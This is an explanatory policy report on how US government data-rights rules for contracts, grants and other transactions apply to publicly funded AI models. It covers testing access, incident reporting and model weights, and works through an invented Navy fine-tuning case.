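# Government data rights as leverage over the safety of publicly funded AI

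## What data rights are and why they might matter for AI safety

Data rights are the licences a government receives to use, copy and disclose the technical data and software connected with its contracts. They do not make the government the owner of either. *Better Buying Power* (Defense Department Data Rights Team, 2014) describes the term as shorthand for licence rights in technical data and computer software. Technical data is recorded scientific or technical information, such as design data, maintenance data and software documentation. Computer software covers executable code, source code and related design details. In the United States, data rights have mattered mostly for weapons and other equipment. If an agency may not show a maintenance manual to a second company, for example, it has to go back to the first company for repairs, at whatever price that company asks.

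Federal agencies now pay for a good deal of artificial intelligence, and they might be able to use their data-rights licences to make it safer, by testing a model, learning when it fails, or setting conditions on how a company builds it. Whether they can depends largely on the kind of agreement the agency signed and who paid for the development, because these determine the licence it receives.

### How public money reaches AI

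An ordinary federal contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchases. If nothing on the market meets a need, an agency can write its own requirements and negotiate with a developer. Tillipman argues in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) that this route gives agencies the most room to settle data rights, transparency and permitted uses. It is also slow. According to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said awarding a FAR contract can take up to two years.

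Agencies get most of their AI more quickly, by buying commercial products, which vendors already sell to the public, on commercial terms. The vendor does not have to give the government wider rights than other customers get. An agency can ask for more, but the vendor has to agree and will often want more money. Sometimes the agency makes no separate purchase, because the AI comes as an upgrade to office software it already licenses. In other cases, the agency orders from a catalogue run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, and, as Tillipman points out, inherits whatever terms GSA accepted. Executive orders and FAR changes in 2025 pushed agencies further towards commercial products and central catalogues, so current policy favours the purchases that leave the least room for special terms.

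Other transactions lie outside the FAR. Congress lets certain agencies use them for research, prototypes and some production. The two sides negotiate the terms, so an agency could get very broad access to a model or almost none. GAO has warned that these agreements risk less accountability and transparency than FAR contracts.

Grants, finally, pay for research or another public purpose, where a contract buys something for the agency's own use. A cooperative agreement is a close relative of the grant in which the agency stays involved in the work. Grants have carried most of the money, on the count in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI:

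| Route | AI-related awards, 2013–24 | Total, 2013–24 | 2024 alone | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 22,364 | $15.9 billion | $5.05 billion | $304,000 |
| Contracts | 3,347 | $3.9 billion | $0.69 billion | $150,000 |
| Other transactions | 185 | $0.65 billion | $0.12 billion | about $1 million |

The health department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) each supplied roughly 40% of the grant money in 2024. The Defense Department supplied only about 2% of it but accounted for about three quarters of that year's spending through contracts and other transactions.

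Federal spending on AI contracts has jumped since then. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found 1,743 contracts that mention AI in their descriptions and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under them. Their potential value was $91.8 billion, 98.9% of it in defence, but that is a ceiling and agencies may never spend most of it. The keyword search will also miss AI that arrives inside an office suite and include contracts in which AI is a minor part of the work.

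### Owning a model, licensing it and having a copy

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, study its inner workings and train it further. Owning the weights, having the right to use them and having a copy are separate matters. Typically the company owns the weights and keeps every copy in data centres it controls, while the agency has a licence to use the model.

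GAO reviewed 13 AI acquisitions and found that most of the contracts were for services, and that most of the licences in them covered software supplied as a service, which the customer uses over a network. OpenAI describes its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon as cloud-only and says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety software surrounding the model. The military may use that model for all lawful purposes without having a copy to inspect.

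A licence to use data or software does not entitle the government to a copy. *Better Buying Power* notes that the standard defence clauses do not require a contractor to deliver any data or software, so each contract has to list what the contractor must hand over. An agency can also have data that it lacks the right to share. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought an AI service that assessed storm and disaster damage from aerial images, but officials told GAO they could not share the results with state and federal partners because the agency had not obtained the necessary data rights when it signed the contract.

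Licences can also be expensive. The Army turned down a proposal to license the AI in a new combat vehicle for around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which came to more than $500 million annually on top of the price of the vehicles.

### Three things an agency might want

Evaluation access is the ability of a government or an independent tester to examine and test a model. In its most limited form, the tester sends the model questions and reads the answers, which any customer can do. GSA already does something like this for USAi, a platform that offers agencies several companies' models. Its staff run performance tests on the leading models and compare the results over time, which requires no special data rights. A tester who has the weights can do much more, such as fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.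 Records of how the company trained and tested the model would also help.

Guidance from the White House budget office in 2025 tells agencies to test AI before buying it and to be able to monitor it afterwards, using test data that the vendor cannot see. Agencies need suitable tests as well as access, and officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet.

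Incident reporting is a company's duty to tell the government when its system fails, is breached or behaves dangerously. Outside testers will miss some failures, particularly those that appear only after months of use or inside the company's own network, so the government depends on the company to report them.

Safety conditions are requirements that a company accepts in return for public money, covering how it builds, tests or guards a model, or how anyone uses it. These conditions can make a model less restricted as well as more restricted. The military asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines requests, according to records that Biddle (2026) described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. There may be good reasons to want fewer refusals in military work,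 where ordinary questions concern weapons. But the agency writing the contract decides what counts as safe, so safety conditions in government contracts won't necessarily make AI safer.

### The public paid, so the public should be able to inspect

The case for using data rights this way starts from fairness. Taxpayers bore part of the cost and risk, so they should not have to take the result on trust. The law already partly reflects this idea, because the government's licence generally grows with its share of the development cost. Under the broadest licences, an agency may share technical data and software with outsiders. If it held a model's weights, training code and test records under such a licence, it could give them all to an independent laboratory without the developer's permission or a new law from Congress. The developer could not fairly complain, because it agreed to these terms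 in exchange for funding.

There is also a practical case for data rights. The Defense Department has reported lower readiness and higher upkeep costs for weapons where it failed to get the data rights it needed, and depending on an AI model that only its maker can examine looks like the same mistake. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its models in full, makes a similar complaint about research in *Open by design* (2026), arguing that without the weights, training data and methods, scientists are "left studying a black box".

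The first doubt about using data rights for AI safety is that a licence lets the government use material it has, but gives it no power to supervise the company that made the material. The government could learn a lot from the training code of last year's model, but even an unlimited licence to that code would not compel the developer to report a break-in this year or delay a risky model next year.

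This doubt applies more to some aims than to others. A licence serves evaluation access best, since a tester mostly needs material and permission. Incident reporting and safety conditions concern what the company does in future, so the agreement has to spell out those duties. FEMA ran into this problem with a second AI system, which helped communities draft plans for reducing disaster risk. The agency used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, and officials told GAO that the contract's terms did not let them require the vendor to carry out testing after the award. A broader licence to the system's data would not have helped, because they needed the vendor to commit to testing.

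If data rights give an agency its own copy of a model that stays fixed, the agency can test it and so seems to have less need of promises. But vendors keep updating the models they run as services, so a copy delivered in January may differ a good deal from the system agency staff are using by June.

### Bought, customised and grant-built models

How strong the argument is depends on what the public actually paid for, and here it helps to keep three cases apart.

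A *bought* model is one that a company develops with its own money and then sells to the government. The current examples are sold under GSA's OneGov agreements, which set government-wide terms for technology purchases. Google charged $0.47 per agency for a year of Gemini for Government and extended its agreement again in November 2026 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Anthropic offers federal agencies 40% off usage of its Claude models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). OpenAI's agreement runs through 2028 and now charges by consumption (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes GSA's terms, says that the discount is 50% and that OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and cost savings.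 GSA can therefore get a reporting duty out of a discount deal, although this one does not cover dangerous failures. The argument from funding is weak for these models, since a price of $0.47 per agency gives the government little claim to have paid for Gemini.

A *customised* model is developed privately, and the government then pays to adapt it, perhaps by fine-tuning it on military data or changing its safeguards. The nearest large example is the set of other transaction agreements that the Defense Department signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. They were meant to speed the adoption of AI across the department, which includes more than customisation. By September 2026 the department had begun to deploy frontier models (the most capable of their time) that Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic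 by October*, called "military-tuned". Customised models are legally the most awkward case because fine-tuning usually alters the same weights that private money produced, which makes it hard to say where the publicly funded part begins.

A *grant-built* model is developed with public funds from the start, either through a grant or at a national laboratory, a research centre that the government owns and a contractor usually runs. The clearest current example is Ai2's Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure project, which is to produce AI models for scientists. NSF is contributing $75 million under a cooperative agreement and the chip maker NVIDIA is contributing $77 million, so even here slightly more than half the money is private. Ai2 is to release models with complete weights and training data over five years, according to Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*.

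Anyone with the hardware can test such a model without relying on a government licence. The openness also extends beyond the final model. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into earlier exploratory work, which a developer that handed over only the final weights would keep to itself. The public has its strongest claim to inspect a model like this, but it also has the least need for data rights to do so, because openness was the point of the award.

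### How small the public share is

The federal awards for AI in the table above total about $5.9 billion for 2024. Corporate investment in AI that year was over $250 billion, more than forty times as much, according to Stanford figures that GAO cites. Neither total isolates frontier models, and much of the federal money goes to research that only uses AI, so the comparison probably overstates the public share of frontier funding.

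A single developer's spending gives a better sense of scale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of 2026. By the end of September, the figure for the year had reached $18.808 billion, according to Sacra, a private research firm. This includes serving customers as well as training new models. It averages roughly $69 million a day, so NSF's whole five-year contribution to the Ai2 project would have covered a little over 26 hours of this spending. All the federal AI awards that Stanford HAI counted over twelve years total about $20.5 billion, only slightly more than Anthropic spent in those nine months.

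NSF says that the cost of creating powerful models has outgrown the budgets of university laboratories and federally funded researchers. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Nearly every frontier model an agency can use today is therefore a purchased model or a customised version of one, and the government is mainly a customer of the developer. A customer that might spend tens of billions of dollars can ask for a great deal before it signs a contract, regardless of who paid for the training.

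## How the rules allot rights in data and software

An agency that negotiates no special terms still gets a licence to the data and software a contractor delivers, and the procurement rules determine how broad that licence is. In defence contracts, its breadth depends on whether the material is technical data or software, whether it is commercial, who paid to develop it, whether the publicly funded parts can be separated from the privately funded ones, and whether the two sides negotiated a special licence. Civilian agencies use a simpler clause, while grants and other transactions have their own arrangements.

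Suppose a company uses its own money to write a program that plans truck routes, and the Army then pays it to add a module for icy roads.

### The text in force

Most writing on data rights cites three clauses from the codified defence regulations: DFARS 252.227-7013 for technical data, -7014 for software and -7015 for technical data about commercial products. Defense Department (DoD) contracting officers have had to use different wording since 1 February 2026, when DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* took effect. A class deviation is a standing instruction to use substitute text until the department withdraws it or writes it into the regulations. This one merged -7013 and -7014 into a single clause and renumbered several others.

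| Subject | Codified clause | Clause since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical data, non-commercial | 252.227-7013 | 252.227-7989 |
| Software, non-commercial | 252.227-7014 | 252.227-7989 |
| Technical data about commercial products | 252.227-7015 | 252.227-7990 |
| Small-business research programmes | 252.227-7018 | 252.227-7993 |
| Duties of contractors who receive restricted material | 252.227-7025 | 252.227-7994 |
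| Deferred ordering | 252.227-7027 | 252.227-7995 |

A contract signed before the change generally keeps its old clauses, so both sets of numbers are in use. The substance changed very little, and the funding test for technical data reads almost the same in the codified version, DFARS *Subpart 227.71*. In the new wording, the legend that contractors must print on restricted software still cites -7014, and several paragraphs refer to items 12 to 15 of a list that ends at 11. According to *DoD Issues FAR and DFARS Revolutionary Overhaul Class Deviations*, a summary by the consultancy Redstone GCI, the government planned to propose formal rules for public comment in fiscal 2026, so the numbers may change again.

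The civilian rules went through the same overhaul. GSA says the changes to its part of the rulebook mainly make the language plainer and easier to read, and the law firm PilieroMazza sees most of them the same way. The main civilian clause is still FAR 52.227-14.

### Technical data and software

The legal definition of software is wider than the everyday one. It covers code, design details, algorithms, formulae and related material that would let someone reproduce or rebuild the program, but not databases. Financial and management information counts as neither data nor software under the rules, so an agency could not normally use data rights to find out what a company had spent on testing.

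The distinction between technical data and software matters most when the work was privately funded, because the narrow licence for software is much more restrictive than the one for technical data. The definitions do not mention model weights, and it isn't obvious which one applies to them.

### The commercial default

Software counts as commercial if it was developed or is regularly used for non-government purposes and has been sold, licensed or offered to the public. A product still in development also counts if it will be on sale in time for delivery. So does one that needs only minor modification. A modification is minor if it leaves the software's non-government function largely intact or if vendors customarily make it for other customers.

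No DFARS clause sets the government's rights in commercial software. The agency takes the licence that the vendor customarily offers the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal procurement law or does not meet users' needs. An agency that wants more rights has to negotiate for them. DoD forbids its contracting officers to require vendors to grant extra rights or to provide technical information that the public does not normally get, except information that documents changes made at government expense.

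If the company already sells its route planner to haulage firms, and the icy-roads module is a minor modification, the Army gets roughly the same rights as a haulage firm. Paying for the module can get the Army a description of the change but not a wider licence, because the funding test does not apply to commercial software.

This is probably the most important rule for AI, because companies sell nearly every frontier model as a commercial product. An agency can argue that the ordinary licence does not meet its needs because it has to test the model more thoroughly than other customers do. That is a good reason to negotiate, and to buy elsewhere if the vendor refuses, but it does not entitle the agency to the access it needs for testing.

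Public funding has more effect on the government's rights in technical data about a commercial product, such as the drawings for a drone that farmers can also buy. If the government paid for part of the development, the non-commercial clause governs the data about that part and gives the government the broader rights that come with public funding. Under -7990, the agency can use data about the privately funded remainder internally, but not to manufacture more of the product. It needs the company's written permission to show the data to outsiders, except for emergency repairs and for certain support contractors. Agencies must presume that private money paid for all of a commercial product's development unless they can produce evidence to the contrary.

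### Who paid

The government's licence to noncommercial data and software generally depends on who paid to develop them. The table lists the standard defence licences, with the two commercial ones for comparison.

| Licence | When it applies | Use inside government | Sharing outside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Government paid for all development | Any | Anyone, for any purpose |
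| Government purpose rights | Mixed funding | Any | Government purposes only, normally for five years, then unlimited |
| Limited rights (technical data) | All private funding | Any except manufacture | Emergency repair, support contractors and some foreign governments; otherwise with written permission |
| Restricted rights (software) | All private funding | One computer at a time, with backups and modification | Some service contractors, emergency repair and support contractors |
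| Commercial technical data | Private funding, commercial product | Any except making more of the product | Emergency repair and support contractors; otherwise with written permission |
| Commercial software | Commercial software, whoever paid | Whatever the vendor's licence allows | Whatever the vendor's licence allows |

A government purpose is any activity in which the United States government is a party. That includes competitive purchasing, so if the company and the Army had shared the cost of the icy-roads module, the Army could show the code to rival firms and ask them to bid for the next version. It could also give the code to an outside laboratory to test on the government's behalf. Neither the rival firms nor the laboratory could use the code commercially.

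The recipient must accept fairly heavy terms, either in a standard nondisclosure agreement or in an equivalent contract clause. Under the standard agreement, it may pass the material only to its own suppliers and subcontractors. It must destroy every copy by an agreed date and cover the government's costs if anyone misuses the material, and the developer can sue it directly. A small testing laboratory might hesitate to sign such an agreement.

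Government purpose rights become unlimited after five years unless the parties agree on another period. The period starts when they sign the contract that requires the development, not when the company delivers. If a module takes three years to build, the company has two years of protection left. Under the codified DFARS text, officials were to negotiate a longer period where five years would not give the company enough time to commercialise its work. A frontier model can become outdated in five years, so the government may have little left to learn from it by the time it gets unlimited rights.

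Restricted rights are the narrowest. An agency may run the program on one computer at a time, keep backup copies and modify it. It may transfer the program to another agency if it destroys its own copies and tells the owner. Unless the contract allows more, only one processor may access the program. This limit suits desktop programs better than software that runs in a data centre. Service contractors may see the software to fix faults, combine it with other programs or respond to urgent tactical situations. Recipients who sign the standard agreement may not decompile or reverse engineer it. But the clause refers to software "reverse engineered by the Government", which implies that the government's own staff may reverse engineer a program when they are modifying it.

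### What counts as private money

The test depends largely on accounting. Development is at private expense if the company charged the costs to indirect cost pools or did not allocate them to a government contract. An indirect cost pool is a set of overheads, often including the company's own research programme, that the company spreads across its work. A contractor can recover part of those overheads through the prices the government pays and still treat the research as private. Funding is mixed only if the company charges some of the development cost directly to a government contract.

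If the Army pays a fixed price for the module and the company overspends, the extra development cost does not count when the parties decide who paid for development. Without this rule, a company could bid low, overrun and then claim greater rights on the grounds that it had co-funded the work.

Rights also depend on when a program was developed. The rules treat a program as developed once it has run successfully and its makers have tested it enough for reasonable experts to expect it to do its job, even if it is not ready for sale. If the company had reached that point with the icy-roads module before the Army signed, the contract would not make the module publicly funded.

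Rights in technical data depend on who paid to develop the item, component or process that the data describes, not who paid to record the information. If the Army pays a manufacturer to draw up detailed plans of a pump that the manufacturer designed with its own money, the Army normally gets only limited rights in the plans. Where the data does not concern any item, component or process, as with a conceptual study, the licence depends on who paid to create the data.

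### Separating public and private parts

Paying for one part of a software system does not give the government broad rights in all of it. Agencies should determine who funded each part, down to the smallest that can practicably be separated from the rest. DoD's example is a subroutine that performs a specific function. If the route planner is not commercial, and the Army alone paid for the icy-roads module, the Army has unlimited rights in the module and restricted rights in the planner.

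This is a reasonable way to protect a company that brings years of its own work to a small government job. It also means the government can have unlimited rights in a component that is almost useless by itself. An outside tester who has the icy-roads code but not the planner would struggle to find out whether the combined system sends trucks onto frozen lakes.

If the parts cannot be separated, mixed funding should lead to government purpose rights in the whole, which would be better for the Army. The company therefore has good reason to keep publicly and privately funded work apart and to record how it does so. It must identify restricted material before the award where it can, and mark it on delivery. The rules presume that the government has unlimited rights in unmarked material, and disputes over markings can last for years.

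### Negotiating a special licence

The agency and the company can negotiate their own licence if the standard one does not suit them. The government can buy wider rights or accept narrower ones in return for something else, but for non-commercial material it may not accept less than limited rights in technical data or restricted rights in software. The company does not have to grant more than the standard licence gives, but under -7989 it must enter negotiations promptly when the government asks for more than limited or restricted rights in material covered by them.

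DFARS bars a contracting officer from requiring bidders, as a condition of award, to give up more than the standard rights in privately funded software or technical data. When choosing between bids, however, the officer may consider how a bidder's restrictions would affect the government. For example, the Army cannot require every bidder to hand over its privately funded source code, but it can prefer a bidder that offers to.

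DoD also says officials should generally negotiate for more rights only when they need to disclose the material outside the government, or when they expect competition to save more than the rights will cost. Independent safety testing fits the first reason well. The contract must then list the material and the additional rights, including who may receive the material and what they may do with it. A promise to cooperate with testing would not be a data licence, although the same contract could include both.

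### Small companies get more protection

The funding test has a large exception for the Small Business Innovation Research programme and its counterpart for companies that work with research institutions. Under both programmes, the government may pay for all the work and still get only limited rights in the technical data and restricted rights in the software.

DoD's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024), which introduced the current terms for defence contracts in January 2025, replaced an extendable five-year protection period with a single period of 20 years from the award. When protection ends, the government now gets permanent government purpose rights instead of unlimited rights. A start-up that wins such an award in December 2026 could therefore keep the narrow terms until December 2046.

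Data from later contracts that extend the original work with money from outside the programme gets the same protection. The agency can negotiate for wider rights only after the award, by mutual agreement, and may not make that agreement a condition of the award. DoD justified the terms as necessary to protect small companies' intellectual property, which makes sense if the aim is to draw new firms into defence work. The terms also give the government about the same access to the work of young AI companies on this route whether it funds all of that work or none.

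### Data with unlimited rights whoever paid

The government gets unlimited rights in some data even when private money paid for the product. Under the non-commercial clause, the most useful such data for safety work are the studies, analyses and test data that a contractor produces because the contract specified that work. If the Army's contract calls for a winter trial of the route planner, the Army gets unlimited rights in the trial data. It could give the results to another agency, a rival company or the public, even though the planner remains private.

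This heading covers only results from tests that the agency orders, not from trials that the company ran before the contract or later on its own initiative. The provision is also missing from the clause for technical data about commercial products and from the one for small-business research. An agency that buys an AI product on commercial terms and wants to publish the product's safety test results should get written permission.

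The government also gets unlimited rights in *form, fit and function data*. This data describes a product's overall physical, functional and performance characteristics in enough detail to identify an interchangeable replacement. For the route planner, it might include the inputs it accepts, the outputs it returns and how fast it has to respond. The civilian definition expressly excludes source code, algorithms, processes, formulae and flow charts. Testers can learn from this data what a system should do, which helps them design tests, but very little about why it fails.

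The government also has unlimited rights in the data it needs for installation, operation, maintenance or training, including software manuals but not detailed manufacturing or process data. When a commenter on the proposed small-business rule objected to a separate entry for software manuals, DoD replied that federal law already prevents contractors from restricting such material. It added that the category is narrow, covering manuals, installation instructions and similar items that explain what software can do or how to use it. An internal safety report probably would not qualify. For commercial software, the vendor's licence governs the manuals instead.

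The list also includes corrections to data that the government supplied, and anything the company has already made public or released without restrictions.

### The civilian clause

In civilian agency contracts, by contrast, the government's rights depend mainly on whether data, including software, is *first produced in the performance of the contract*. If it is, FAR 52.227-14 generally gives the government unlimited rights. The civilian rules have no standard middle category like government purpose rights, so a company that adds some of its own money to new work does not automatically reduce the government's licence. An agency can authorise a different clause for research that it sponsors jointly with a company.

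If the Transportation Department had ordered the icy-roads module, it would ordinarily have unlimited rights in the code. But a minor modification of private software keeps the original's status, so the company would have every reason to call the module minor. With the agency's permission, the company can also claim copyright in software it wrote under the contract. The government then keeps a broad licence to reproduce and adapt the software, but not to distribute it to the public.

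The civilian clause is much weaker for private material. In its basic form, the contractor may withhold qualifying private data and software and deliver form, fit and function data instead. *FAR Overhaul*, the replacement text for civilian agencies, keeps several optional additions, called Alternates, that change this:

- Alternate II lets the agency require delivery of private technical data with limited rights.
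- Alternate III does the same for private software with restricted rights.
- Alternate V lets the agency inspect data, including withheld data, at the contractor's premises.

Under Alternate II, the agency can list purposes for which it may show the data to outsiders. One example in the regulations is "Evaluation by nongovernment evaluators", which is close to what independent AI testing requires. The agency has to add this purpose to the limited-rights notice in the contract.

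Alternate V is the standard data clause that comes closest to granting evaluation access. The contracting officer can send someone, including a person from outside the government, to examine data at the company's site. The right lasts until three years after the agency has accepted everything due under the contract. But the inspector may only check whether the company has classified its data correctly and evaluate its work under the contract. The parties may also exempt particular items from inspection. An inspector who wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon would need to connect that question to the contracted work.

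For commercial software, civilian agencies, like the Defense Department, by default take the licence the vendor customarily offers the public if it is lawful and meets their needs. The contract must state the government's rights to use, disclose, modify, distribute and reproduce the software. The contract's terms override the vendor's standard agreement where the two conflict, so a contracting officer can use the contract to add testing terms if the vendor accepts them.

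### Getting the data delivered

None of these contract licences obliges the company to hand anything over. If the Army has unlimited rights in the icy-roads code, it has the legal right to publish the source code. But if the contract calls only for a working program, the company can deliver the program and withhold the source code.

A defence contract should give a delivery date, acceptance standards and, where practicable, a separate price for each item it requires. If delivered technical data does not meet the requirements, the contract can allow the department to withhold up to 10% of the contract price until the contractor corrects the data or the two sides agree on a price reduction. *Better Buying Power* warns against accepting only permission to view data on the contractor's system, because "Mere access may not protect the Government's interests." It recommends a priced option, which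 fixes the cost of data or rights that an agency may need later. An agency that waits until it depends on one supplier will probably pay more.

*Deferred ordering* helps when an agency does not yet know what it will need. In a defence contract with clause -7995, the agency can order technical data or software that the contractor generated while doing the work. It can do so until three years after accepting all other items due under the contract or three years after the contract ends, whichever is later. *Better Buying Power* suggests a data accession list to help the agency keep track of what it can order.

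"Generated" means first created in the performance of that contract. The Army could later order the source code of the icy-roads module, but not of the route planner, which the company had written before the contract. The same guide describes deferred delivery, which applies when the agency already knows what it wants and leaves only the date open. The 2026 section on the subject provides only for deferred ordering.

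The civilian equivalent, FAR 52.227-16, normally goes into research and development contracts, except small ones with universities. It is broader because it covers data the contractor "specifically used" in the work as well as data it first produced. But a contractor that may withhold private material under the main clause may also withhold it under this one, unless the contract includes Alternate II or III. The agency pays for converting, copying and delivering the data it orders. It can also agree in advance that certain items will be exempt from ordering.

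Deferred ordering could help after an AI system has failed. An agency rarely knows at the start which test logs or training records an investigator will want, and these clauses would let it ask for existing records once it knows. But the agency first has to learn of the failure some other way.

### Which support contractors may see restricted data

Agencies often lack the staff to examine complicated technology themselves, and the defence rules let them show limited and restricted material to a *covered Government support contractor* without the owner's permission. Such a contractor is a company hired mainly to give the government independent and impartial advice or technical help in overseeing a programme. A company hired mainly to supply a product does not qualify.

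The adviser must not be affiliated with the main contractor or its immediate subcontractors on the programme, or with any direct competitor that supplies similar products. Its contract must also contain clause -7994, which limits what it may do with restricted material. An independent testing organisation that advised the Pentagon on an AI programme might meet these conditions, but a rival AI developer would not.

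The government must notify the owner of the disclosure. The owner may require the adviser to sign a nondisclosure agreement with it, but the agreement cannot add conditions beyond those in the standard clause unless the adviser agrees. This limit is important for independent testing, because without it a developer could forbid tests it disliked. The adviser may still use software only to support the management and oversight of the programme, and must stay within the one-computer limit.

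Support contractors can get similar access at civilian agencies. If a contract includes Alternate III, they may use restricted software under the same limits as the agency. For private technical data, the agency must name support contractors in the notice that Alternate II adds.

None of this applies automatically to commercial software. The vendor's licence decides whether a support contractor may use the product, and under what conditions.

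### Grants and other transactions

Most federal money for AI research has been awarded through grants, which use neither the funding test nor these clauses. The government-wide grant rule, 2 CFR 200.315, as revised in 2024, lets the recipient hold copyright in work it develops under the award. The agency keeps a royalty-free and irrevocable right to reproduce, publish or otherwise use the work for federal purposes, and to authorise others to do so. The rule does not narrow this licence when a private partner shares the cost, as NVIDIA does in the Ai2 project.

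The rule also gives the government the right to *obtain* data produced under the award and to let others receive and use it for federal purposes. On paper this is stronger than a contract licence, because it partly serves as a delivery requirement. The scope of "data" is less clear. The same section defines research data, for certain freedom-of-information requests, as the recorded factual material that scientists need to validate findings, and it excludes trade secrets and commercial information. A university could argue that a trained model is a copyrighted work and not data. Even then, the agency's licence in copyrighted works lets it make the university release them through a public access repository that the agency designates. An agency that wants its own copy of a model, without publishing it, can avoid the argument by requiring delivery in the award. Agencies may apply the rule to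 companies that receive grants, but they do not have to.

Other transactions begin with no standard licence. The FAR and DFARS data clauses, and the DFARS ban on demanding private rights as a condition of award, apply only if the parties write them in. An agency can ask for a copy of the weights, the developer's test records and permission to share both with a laboratory of its choice, though the developer can refuse. The best time to ask is before the prototype agreement. If the Defense Department chose the developer competitively and the prototype succeeds, Congress allows it to move to production without another competition, but by then the department has lost much of its bargaining power.

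## What data rights would give an agency in an AI contract

In an invented case, a company called Tern has spent $500 million of its own money on a base model, a general-purpose model that Tern can adapt to particular jobs. The Navy pays Tern $20 million for a version fine-tuned to help crews diagnose faults in ship engines, a test suite for that version, and a report on its safety. The contract requires Tern to deliver only the test suite and the report. The model stays on Tern's servers, and crews use it over a network.

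The example also assumes that Tern built the model for military customers and has never offered it to the public. A fine-tuned version of a commercial model can itself be commercial if vendors customarily make that kind of change for other customers, and AI companies routinely sell fine-tuning. If the model were commercial, the funding test would not apply, and the Navy would get whatever rights Tern's ordinary licence gave it.

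On these assumptions, the standard defence clause (-7989) would probably work out like this:

| Item | Probable legal character | Likely licence | Does the Navy have a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Software, but unsettled | Restricted rights | No |
| Fine-tuned weights | Software, but unsettled | Government purpose rights in the whole, or a split between public and private parts | No |
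| Data used to train the base model | Database, perhaps technical data | Limited rights at most | No |
| Engine records the Navy supplied for fine-tuning | Technical data | The Navy keeps its own rights and gets unlimited rights in Tern's corrections | Yes, of the originals |
| Code for training and running the base model | Software | Restricted rights | No |
| Fine-tuning scripts written for the contract | Software | Unlimited rights | No, but it may be able to order one |
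| Test suite | Part software, part technical data | Unlimited rights in the newly written parts | Yes |
| Safety test report | Technical data | Unlimited rights | Yes |
| Usage logs | Partly technical data, partly neither | Unclear unless negotiated | No |

### Whether weights are software, data or neither

*How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* (Evans and Conroy, 2024) points out that the government's data-rights framework dates from an era of hardware specifications and early software. The framework has no category for model weights, the numbers that training produces.

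There is a good argument that weights are software. The legal definition includes material that someone would need to rebuild a program, and nobody could rebuild Tern's model from its code alone without repeating the $500 million training run. Evans and Conroy, lawyers at Steptoe, mostly take this view. They describe updated parameters (weights) as a modification to code and assume an AI model can qualify as commercial software.

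But a weights file also resembles a database, which the defence rules exclude from software and define as a collection of data in a form that a computer can process. The file contains only numbers, which a separate program reads to produce answers. A database's contents can be technical data if they are scientific or technical, and the civilian definition in FAR 52.227-14 expressly includes such databases. The weights of a model that diagnoses engine faults would probably qualify. The weights of a general model, trained on novels and court judgments as well as engineering manuals, are less obviously "technical".

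The third possibility is that weights are neither. In *Acquiring Machine-Readable Data*, two Air Force lawyers, Bowne and Holte, argue that the defence clauses cover only their defined categories and give the government no rights in datasets. They rely on a Court of Federal Claims decision that a contractor's vendor lists were not technical data. If weights fall outside both categories, the Navy has only the rights its contract spells out. Bowne and Holte recommend negotiating for those rights, and think the government should get unlimited or government purpose rights in any model trained on data it owns.

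The software reading seems the most natural because the definition covers what someone would need to recreate the program. It is still uncertain, because the decision Bowne and Holte cite concerned vendor lists and DoD kept the old definitions when it rewrote the clause in February 2026.

The Navy would be better off if the base weights counted as technical data rather than software. Restricted rights in software limit use to one computer, but large models normally run across many processors, so on a literal reading the Navy might have a licence to a model it could not run. Limited rights in technical data have no such restriction on use inside the government. Tern would therefore want the weights to count as software. In either case, the Navy should want the contract to name the weights and state the licence.

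### How much $20 million might buy

The Navy has paid for less than 4% of the $520 million that went into the fine-tuned model. But the rules set no minimum share for mixed funding. If nobody can separate the public part from the private part, the Navy gets government purpose rights in the whole file, including everything the model learned during Tern's own training run. It could give the weights to an outside laboratory, or to a rival of Tern's for government work. After five years it would have unlimited rights and could publish the weights.

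The Navy's rights depend largely on how Tern does the fine-tuning. One common method leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small additional file, called an adapter, that changes how the model responds. The adapter is easy to separate from the base model, so the Navy would have unlimited rights in the adapter and restricted rights in the base model. But the adapter is useless without the model it was trained for.

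Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the original file, which makes the Navy's claim much stronger. Tern could reply that anyone can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get exactly the part the Navy paid for. The Navy could answer that a list of differences does nothing by itself, unlike the subroutine that DoD uses as its example of a separable part. Both arguments are reasonable, and the rules do not resolve the dispute.

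A contractor generally has to prove that it developed software at private expense. Evans and Conroy expect companies to find this difficult, because they may not have records showing which parts of a neural network changed during a contract. The problem can also affect later contracts. Defence contractors have to identify material in which the government already has rights, and they are not allowed to charge for those rights again. If Tern builds its next model on the Navy's version and cannot trace which parts came from it, Tern risks being accused of making false claims for payment. A sensible company would at least save a dated copy of its base weights before starting work.

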